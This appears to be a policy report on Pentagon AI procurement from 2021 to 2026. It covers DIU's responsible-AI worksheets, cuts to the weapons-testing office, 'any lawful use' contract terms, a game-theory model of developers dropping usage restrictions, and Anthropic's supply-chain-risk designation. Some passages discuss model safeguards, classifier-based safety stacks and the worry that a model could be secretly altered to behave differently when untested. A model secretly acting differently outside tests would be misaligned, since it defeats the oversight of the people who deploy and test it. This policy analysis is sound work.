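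A spokesperson told VentureBeat (2021) that the guidelines were "highly prescriptive", but DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, which covers 11 companies that piloted them, makes them sound more like a structured conversation. A contract could require a company to complete a worksheet to the Unit's satisfaction. To complete it, the team had to identify and record a problem, but not necessarily solve it.

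According to the review, some companies gave answers too short to assess. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias because this might reveal how its algorithm worked, and it agreed only after the Unit promised confidentiality. Deployment was the weakest stage. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring a model in use, and many had to rely on the company to monitor itself. The Unit knew of no case in which the Pentagon had audited an AI system after deployment.

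DIU estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three stages. That is very little for a prototype costing millions of dollars, so time was not the main obstacle, at least for the company. The engineering work needed to give good answers could take much longer. The process also depended on technical and ethics specialists at DIU, whom other military offices may not have.

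The Unit also reported that companies that understood the guidelines well tended to perform better overall. It gave no figures, and with 11 companies the pattern could be chance. If it is real, the most likely reason is that good engineers are good at both understanding the guidelines and doing the work. The Unit recommended making the guidelines an evaluation factor by asking about responsible AI in the request for proposals, so that companies could gain an advantage from a good answer.

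It is unclear whether the Unit still uses the worksheets in 2026. The Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* shows that the Pentagon incorporated them into a toolkit for all its AI projects, so they could remain in use there even if the Unit dropped them. But the January 2026 strategy gave "responsible AI" a different meaning. Defense One (2026) quotes a section that promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and focuses on keeping "ideological 'tuning'" out of models, which is a separate subject from harm assessments and monitoring.

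The Unit has also changed. Bennet (2026), in *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*, reported that West was replacing seven technology areas, including AI, with three: unmanned systems, "kill webs" of linked sensors and other equipment, and "10x" technologies. The AI team had led the work on the guidelines. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*, reported that West's deputy took over as acting director in October. No one has publicly announced that the Unit has dropped the guidelines, but there is also no public sign that companies still have to follow them.

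### Cuts to the testing office

While the Pentagon was encouraging faster purchases, it was shrinking the office that checks whether weapons work, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 after several weapons failed in testing or combat. It oversees the military services' tests under realistic conditions, which assess whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications.

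On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that interfered with getting the best systems to troops quickly. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

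GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts before and after the order:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
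| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different starting points. Military Times (2025) reported 82 civilians among a staff of 94, while members of Congress, citing GAO, wrote in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilian posts. By January 2026 it had regained some, including most of those in cyber assessment, which is probably the area most relevant to AI software.

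The office also cut the programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cuts, nearly six in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026. These averages include administrative posts and don't show the loss of specialists. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and that the military was now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented operational flaws. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months.

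GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. The claim that the lost work was redundant is harder to assess because, according to the letter, the Pentagon had provided no analysis as of May 2026 to justify the cuts. Another complaint in the letter is that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Outsiders had used those reports to learn which weapons had problems.

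The cuts may make little direct difference to a typical Unit prototype, because the office mainly oversees programmes above a cost threshold far higher than the prototype's $3.8 million. They matter more when a successful prototype grows into a large programme. The military often manages such programmes through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early production. According to the letter, which again cites GAO, there were roughly 110 of these efforts in February 2026, and the office was overseeing 15 of them. The office's staff worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational tests, but GAO did not report that any service had done so.

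### Does buying faster mean testing less?

Most of the time that the Unit tries to save comes before work on the prototype begins, although critics worry that fast-track buying leaves too little time for testing. If the Unit cut the average wait for an agreement from 172 days to 90, the company would start nearly three months earlier and still have 12 to 24 months to build and test. A shorter negotiation harms safety only if the officer leaves out terms that a longer one would have included.

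The danger is greater later, when a military customer with a deadline has to decide whether the prototype has succeeded. The same company can go straight into production, so there may be no other bidder with a reason to point out the prototype's faults. Independent testers would be most useful at this stage, but the Pentagon now has fewer of them.

A five-page pitch could also favour companies that promise the most. A developer that admits its model fails 3% of the time may lose to one that has never measured its failures. The prototype stage partly corrects this, because the company must then show that its product works. The Unit can also pay several companies at once. It made nine agreements from 132 proposals for a project to link satellite networks. It made four for Harmonious Rook, which uses commercial data and AI to detect interference with satellite navigation. Testing rival prototypes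 on the same task can expose weaknesses that a buyer with only one product would miss, although three of the four Harmonious Rook agreements were for customers with different needs.

Supporters argue that fast contracts bring in better engineers. Many software companies avoid defence work because of its accounting rules and long delays, and the Air Force study suggests that a more open process attracts new kinds of companies. The Unit's staff may also choose suppliers better than an ordinary purchasing office would. The military customer for Harmonious Rook told GAO that the industry was changing so quickly that it would have struggled to pick the right supplier alone. These are reasonable grounds for expecting better products from fast contracts, but nobody has shown that the newcomers' products are safer than those of established defence contractors.

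In September 2026 the Unit announced a plan to speed up security clearances for start-ups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). Small companies can't easily pay staff to wait for clearance, so the plan could widen the choice of suppliers. Faster clearances would weaken security if they came from less thorough checks on people, but not if they came from shorter queues.

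The best argument for speed is that users can try a prototype while it is still cheap to change. GAO itself recommends fast, repeated testing, with testers involved from the start. In a December 2025 report quoted in the lawmakers' letter, it found that Pentagon policies for major programmes and the middle tier largely left out these practices. Early trials would be particularly useful for AI, because users ask questions that developers don't expect. But like In-Q-Tel's short trials, they can miss rare failures, so the military would still need specialist testing before relying on a system.

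The Unit's performance measures do little to settle these arguments. It had five performance goals before 2023, and GAO found that only two had measurable targets and time frames. Those two concerned how quickly the Unit signed agreements and finished prototypes. The other three concerned partners' involvement and funding, participation by new suppliers, and the number of products that reached the military. None of the five covered failures in use, security breaches or the results of safety tests.

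Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that the unmeasured task will be neglected in this situation. The Unit missed its 90-day target most of the time, which suggests the pressure was not overwhelming. But a manager who delayed an award to negotiate better testing terms would have made the Unit's figures worse, and no other figure would have shown the benefit.

In August 2023 the Unit adopted a new aim of delivering technology on a large scale for the military's most urgent needs. It planned to set measurable goals for this by February 2024 but still had none in September 2024. William Russell, who led GAO's review, told DefenseScoop (2025) that the Unit had proved it could produce prototypes quickly and now needed goals and measures to judge its progress. The Unit agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, but they did not include a measure of safety. A useful one would be the share of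 delivered products that needed a serious repair or security fix in their first year. The Unit could collect this data from the military offices that use the products.

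## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI developers

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through other transaction agreements, the same contract form that DIU uses. The Pentagon let at least two of them keep their own restrictions on military use. A few months later it began asking developers to drop those restrictions.

### The 2025 agreements

The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs much of the Pentagon's AI work. OpenAI was first, with a prototype agreement listed in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to all four developers, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step job with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work.

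The Pentagon guaranteed very little of the money. CDAO committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the contract's ceiling, and the Department of War listed the same sum for Google. Even the full ceiling was tiny compared with the developers' revenue. In March 2026, HigherGov's contract-tracking page *HQ08832590012* still listed OpenAI's total as about $2 million, although the Pentagon had extended the work by a year to June 2027. The page may not cover classified work or purchases through resellers, so OpenAI could have received more. But a developer that signed in 2025 was probably more interested in the business that might follow than in this money.

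The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The developers agreed to provide their best models, brief officials on what future models might do, and join military staff in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could give them briefings on its missions and test data for military tasks. Good test data helps a developer find and reduce errors, so this part of the agreements probably favours reliability.

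In the agreements, the Pentagon also asked each developer for "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers of its own next models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. She thought their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favoured speculative dangers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is similarly worried about companies helping to test and oversee technology they profit from. The forecasts could be useful because developers know the most about their next models, but the Pentagon would need its own testers to check them.

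The agreements did not require developers to give up their restrictions on use. In a June 2025 statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), OpenAI said that every military use had to follow its usage policies. Those policies forbade customers to develop or use weapons with its models. Anthropic gave the military a looser policy than it gave commercial customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

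### xAI's award and the Grok incident

On 8 July 2025, six days before CDAO's announcement, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed new instructions for the X version of Grok rather than the underlying model. CDAO still gave xAI an award with the same ceiling as the others. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) described xAI as the surprising choice because of the incident.

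The incident clearly did not stop or shrink the award, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully the Pentagon had examined the model. Officials had probably settled the terms before 8 July, and military users would give the model different instructions, so this fault might not recur. But xAI's testing had failed to catch the effects of a change it released to a very large audience, and CDAO could have postponed the announcement with almost no disruption. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four models before the awards, and did not get a full answer.

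Four developers with different safety records got the same ceiling. This suggests that a little more testing would hardly have changed a developer's chance of an award, so p′ for testing was close to zero in the model of the developer's choice. The Pentagon could also have hesitated in January 2026, when regulators in several countries were investigating Grok for producing sexualized images of real people. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) notes that the Pentagon was planning that month to put Grok on both its classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon may have set conditions for xAI in private.

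### The "any lawful use" memo

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo setting out the Pentagon's new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept all lawful uses if it wanted its Claude models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for three million staff.

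Hegseth's main reason was that a supplier's usage policy might forbid something the law allows and commanders need. He also described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making a model reliably do what people intend.) At a meeting with Anthropic in February, he said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon.

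The veto argument has some force. Elected leaders answer to the public for what the armed forces do and a software company does not, so company policies would be a poor general way to govern a military. But the Pentagon can buy a different model, so a usage restriction is much weaker than a veto. Mowshowitz also points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that contractual restrictions are routine in defence purchases. And if the law is the only limit, gaps in it matter more, and Congress wrote much of American surveillance law before anyone could search millions of people's records with a language model.

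Hegseth also wanted the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The deadline leaves the military little time to test a model on military tasks, though it doesn't directly shorten the developer's own testing before release. His other primary criterion was "model objectivity", which in the memo means freedom from ideological tuning. He set no equivalent criterion for error rates, resistance to attack or the security of model weights.

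Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. People will probably use a model less if it often refuses their requests, so tying funding to use discourages built-in safeguards, even though Hegseth did not mention refusals. He also wanted systems with interchangeable parts, so that another company could replace a part without the main contractor's help. That is sensible engineering, but it also makes a developer that rejects the Pentagon's terms easier to replace.

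### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI agreed on terms with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the same day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic for refusing to drop its last two restrictions. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". The company published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day and amended it on 2 March.

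OpenAI says it has three "red lines": its technology may not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits:

- The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, which requires testing in realistic conditions before deployment.
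- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules.
- Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information is forbidden.
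- Domestic law enforcement may use the model only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit.

The March amendment bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers personal data the government buys as well as data it collects. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet signed the revised agreement.

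OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It provides the model only through the cloud and does not install it on "edge" devices, such as drones. It runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that look for forbidden uses and that the company can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help military users, and its safety researchers are also involved. An amended contract that The Intercept obtained allows the company's engineers to work at combatant commands and in theatres of war.

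The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's red line. It applies only where existing rules require human control, and Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy, though OpenAI says the contract holds the military to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published wording supports this for the directive, which it cites by date, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates.

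OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the cloud-only rule excludes. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a model in a distant data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone that is still connected. The cloud-only rule therefore prevents some autonomous uses, and OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and staff to catch the rest.

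Critics of the surveillance terms worry most about the word "intentionally", which a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) was a "get out of jail free card". American agencies that monitor foreigners also collect Americans' messages and call this incidental, so an agency might analyse those messages without breaking the clause. OpenAI has said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that this exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work in the war against Iran. The contract language OpenAI published does not mention the NSA, and OpenAI wrote only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" the exclusion. The amendment does close one gap,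 since Pentagon agencies have bought Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant.

The dispute over the safety stack matters more, because OpenAI's other assurances depend on it. Mowshowitz writes that both sides cared so much about the phrase "all legal use" because they believed it would stop a developer from designing its filters to refuse lawful requests. If it does, OpenAI's classifiers could block only what the contract specifically forbids. OpenAI replies that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, but it has not published a clause that grants this discretion. The amended contract's section on "System Oversight" might contain one, but the government redacted the whole section.

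*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated version of OpenAI's contract requested "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was final, then told Biddle hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not include it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked the company to weaken a built-in safeguard.

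Fewer refusals don't always make a model less safe. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But a contract that calls for as few refusals as possible covers justified refusals as well as mistaken ones.

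OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". Both companies were competing for the same customer, so neither is a neutral judge. OpenAI has a point about enforcement, though. The District Court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov, its model for national security customers, and had no technical means to enforce its usage policy there.

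If OpenAI's description is accurate, it accepted weaker restrictions on use than Anthropic did but kept stronger technical controls. Outsiders cannot test how well those controls work on a classified network. If OpenAI detected a violation, the remedy it mentions is to end the contract, which would be a difficult decision after what happened to Anthropic.

### Google, xAI and the other classified suppliers

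The Pentagon soon made classified agreements with Google and xAI too. On 1 May 2026 it announced eight suppliers for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. DefenseScoop (2026) described these deals as following the contract dispute with Anthropic, which was not on the list. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, describes the permitted uses only as "lawful operational use".

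That phrase is compatible with limits like OpenAI's or no limits. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

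| Developer | Known limits on lawful military use | Control over safeguards | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Trained the model but could not see or block its use | Pentagon replacing it on classified networks |
| OpenAI | Clauses on weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions | Runs its own filters, by its own account | Classified networks and GenAI.mil |
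| Google | None published | Not public | Classified networks and GenAI.mil |
| xAI | None published | Not public | Classified networks and GenAI.mil |

Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By 11 September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The same report mentions early deployments of "military-tuned" models. Such tuning could reduce errors on military tasks, remove safeguards, or do both.

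Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman thinks that contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) summarizes her doubts about whether contracts are suited to governing issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. One good reason for doubt is that the public cannot read most of these contracts. In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would make the Pentagon set reporting requirements for large AI contractors and issue voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

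### Did government deals relax the developers' policies?

Three large developers had relaxed their rules on military use before the Pentagon announced the four awards in July 2025:

| Developer | Change of policy | Government work at the time | 2025 Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024: removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | June 2025, 17 months later |
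| Meta | November 2024: let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models | No comparable agreement announced | None |
| Google | February 2025: dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance | Share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, since 2022 | July 2025, five months later |

For OpenAI and Google, the order of events fits the theory that they changed their rules to win Pentagon contracts. But Meta made a similar change and got none of the four agreements. It gives Llama away, so it had less direct revenue to gain. A few days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama to build a military tool, which would have made a ban on American military use awkward to defend.

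Google won its share of the cloud contract while its pledge was still in force, so the pledge had not prevented it from working with the Pentagon. When it dropped the pledge, it cited global competition for leadership in AI. All three companies faced the same rivals, shared the same concern about China and saw military AI used in Ukraine. Any of these could have led them to change their policies, even if they were not seeking a particular contract.

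A company that has decided to seek defence work will tend to change its policy before it bids. The hope of government business would be part of the cause of that change, but the eventual contract would not be. In any case, the 2025 agreements can't have required developers to drop all their restrictions, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed while theirs still applied.

Events after autumn 2025 are better evidence of influence. The Pentagon made a specific demand, and the developers then moved towards it. In June 2025 OpenAI required every military use to follow its own policies, but the following February it accepted "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, then refused to drop the last two. There is no comparison group, because the Pentagon wanted the same clause from every supplier. But a general change of mood in the industry would not easily explain why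 OpenAI adopted almost the exact wording the Pentagon had requested.

### A game with two developers

Competition can lead developers to drop restrictions that they would both prefer to keep. Suppose two developers want a contract worth 10. If only one drops its restrictions, it wins the whole contract. If both act alike, they split it. Dropping restrictions costs a developer c, which could include lost customers, resignations and its own dislike of the result. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

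| | B keeps restrictions | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps restrictions | 5, 5 | 0, 10 − c |
| A drops them | 10 − c, 0 | 5 − c, 5 − c |

Let c = 3. If B keeps its restrictions, A gets 7 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping them. If B drops its restrictions, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. A does better by dropping its restrictions whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both drop them and get 2 each. If both had kept them, each would have got 5 and the buyer would still have paid 10.

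A developer gains 5 − c by dropping its restrictions, whether the other developer keeps its own, which gives (10 − c) − 5, or drops them, which gives (5 − c) − 0. If c is above 5, the gain is negative, so both developers keep their restrictions and split the contract. Anything that raises c therefore helps to preserve restrictions. Public criticism may have raised c for OpenAI, which strengthened its surveillance terms within three days of the deal. A penalty for refusing has the opposite effect. If the expected penalty is 4, the gain from dropping restrictions rises to 9 − c, so both developers hold out only if c is above 9.

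The game assumes that the buyer will accept restrictions if neither developer offers to drop them. Under Hegseth's memo the buyer will refuse them, so if both developers keep their restrictions, both get nothing. If the cost of dropping restrictions, c, is 3, both developers still drop them. If c is between 5 and 10, exactly one does, because the whole contract is worth more than c but half of it is worth less. Since the buyer needs only one supplier, it can still avoid restrictions when c is high for both developers.

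Adding developers to the original game can also lead one to keep its restrictions while the others drop theirs. With four identical developers and c = 3, three drop their restrictions and earn 10/3 − 3, or about 0.33 each. The fourth earns nothing, but it would lose 0.5 if it dropped its restrictions too, since a quarter of the contract is worth 2.5. This resembles what happened in 2026, although the real developers were not identical and Anthropic gave safety and its values as its reasons for refusing.

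Developers might do better if they expect to compete for a contract every year. Suppose each developer keeps its restrictions until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. Let δ be today's value of a payoff of 1 received next year. With c = 3, keeping restrictions is worth 5/(1 − δ) in total, while dropping them first is worth 7 now and 2 in every later year, or 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping them is worth at least as much if δ is 0.4 or more, a threshold most companies would easily meet.

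But this works only if each developer expects the other to hold out. Anthropic had little reason to expect this, because Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its own terms to every developer. If they all insisted on those terms as a minimum, each would have less to gain by accepting looser ones. A law against the disputed uses would be more reliable, because no developer could win a contract by permitting them.

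## Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain risk designation

After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government tried to stop every federal agency and defence contractor from dealing with the company. The Pentagon could have just ended its agreement with Anthropic, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic sued in two courts, and each side has won once.

### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

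Before the dispute, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest federal cloud-security approvals for unclassified work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her order of 27 August 2026, which decided one of the two lawsuits and relied almost entirely on undisputed facts.

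When the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, Anthropic kept only its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Lin's order doesn't list the restrictions Anthropic gave up. Anthropic's military policy was already fairly permissive, so the two remaining bans probably mattered most to both sides.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei defended the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that Congress never considered when it wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its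 user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two courts later disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its refusal or for the publicity.

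### The ultimatum and the directives

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

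The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. These positions are partly compatible, because a model without the restrictions would no longer limit operations. But if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own software, forcing the company to supply more of it would have increased the danger.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

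Hegseth followed with his own post directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for federal agencies the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The following day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude.

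Michael finished a four-page risk memo afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation that day.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

The Pentagon used two statutes, so there were two lawsuits. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2011. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. The newer, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

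| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Products or systems | Military systems used for national security | Information technology covered by the act |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required by the statute | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
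| Less intrusive measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
| Court that decided Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws allow the Pentagon to exclude a company as a subcontractor as well as a direct supplier. This matters for AI because many contractors build another company's model into their products. Neither law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. An analysis in the legal publication Just Security described the older statute as a narrow power to protect the most sensitive military systems and found that Hegseth's statements went far beyond it. The government's lawyers later conceded that the ban on unrelated business had no statutory basis.

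The word "adversary" in the older law suggests a hostile actor working in secret. Under the newer law, the risk can come from "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which could arguably include a developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain requests.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main principle was that elected officials, who answer to the public, decide what the armed forces do. Amodei accepted part of this argument, agreeing in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions.

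The practical argument was that once analysts and commanders depend on a model, they need to know that it will do what they ask in the middle of an operation. Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. This was more flexible than a flat ban, but a commander under attack could hardly rely on the company to answer the call.

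Michael also described an incident in which an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not claim that the company tried to stop the operation. Before the directives, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Officials still had reason to wonder what would happen if the company objected to a future use.

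The Pentagon's technical worry was that nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. In court, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version to reflect its own moral and policy views, and that tests might not reveal the change. The concern is reasonable because a model can behave well in thousands of tests and differently in a situation the testers never tried. But it applies to every frontier developer, including those the Pentagon was hiring to replace Anthropic.

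Ending only the direct agreement would have left Claude inside products that other contractors sold to the military, which is probably the best argument for a formal exclusion. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this argument in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already let agencies keep barred companies out of many subcontracts.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, his response to Lin's decision, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because this creates uncertainty during operations.

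### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first argument was that it knew its own product. In an email of 15 January, Amodei explained that the restrictions were based on the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. Manufacturers routinely set limits of this kind. A crane's maximum load, for example, depends on what the crane can bear, even if the customer has a legal right to lift something heavier.

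The comparison works less well for surveillance than for autonomous weapons, because a model that searches millions of people's records is dangerous mainly when it works. Anthropic's objection to surveillance rested largely on gaps in the law and on its own values, and the company told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. If reliability were the only concern, Anthropic could promise to lift each restriction once the model passed an agreed test, but it would probably keep the surveillance restriction even then.

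Anthropic's refusal was a political judgement as well as a technical one, as the Pentagon complained. But the government had other suppliers and could have stopped buying from Anthropic. Democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject a contract with limits it dislikes, but it doesn't justify making a boot manufacturer stop using Claude.

Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar made a narrower version of this point to the appeals judges in May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), he argued that Hegseth had to try less intrusive measures first, and that a government unhappy with a model can decline to buy it.

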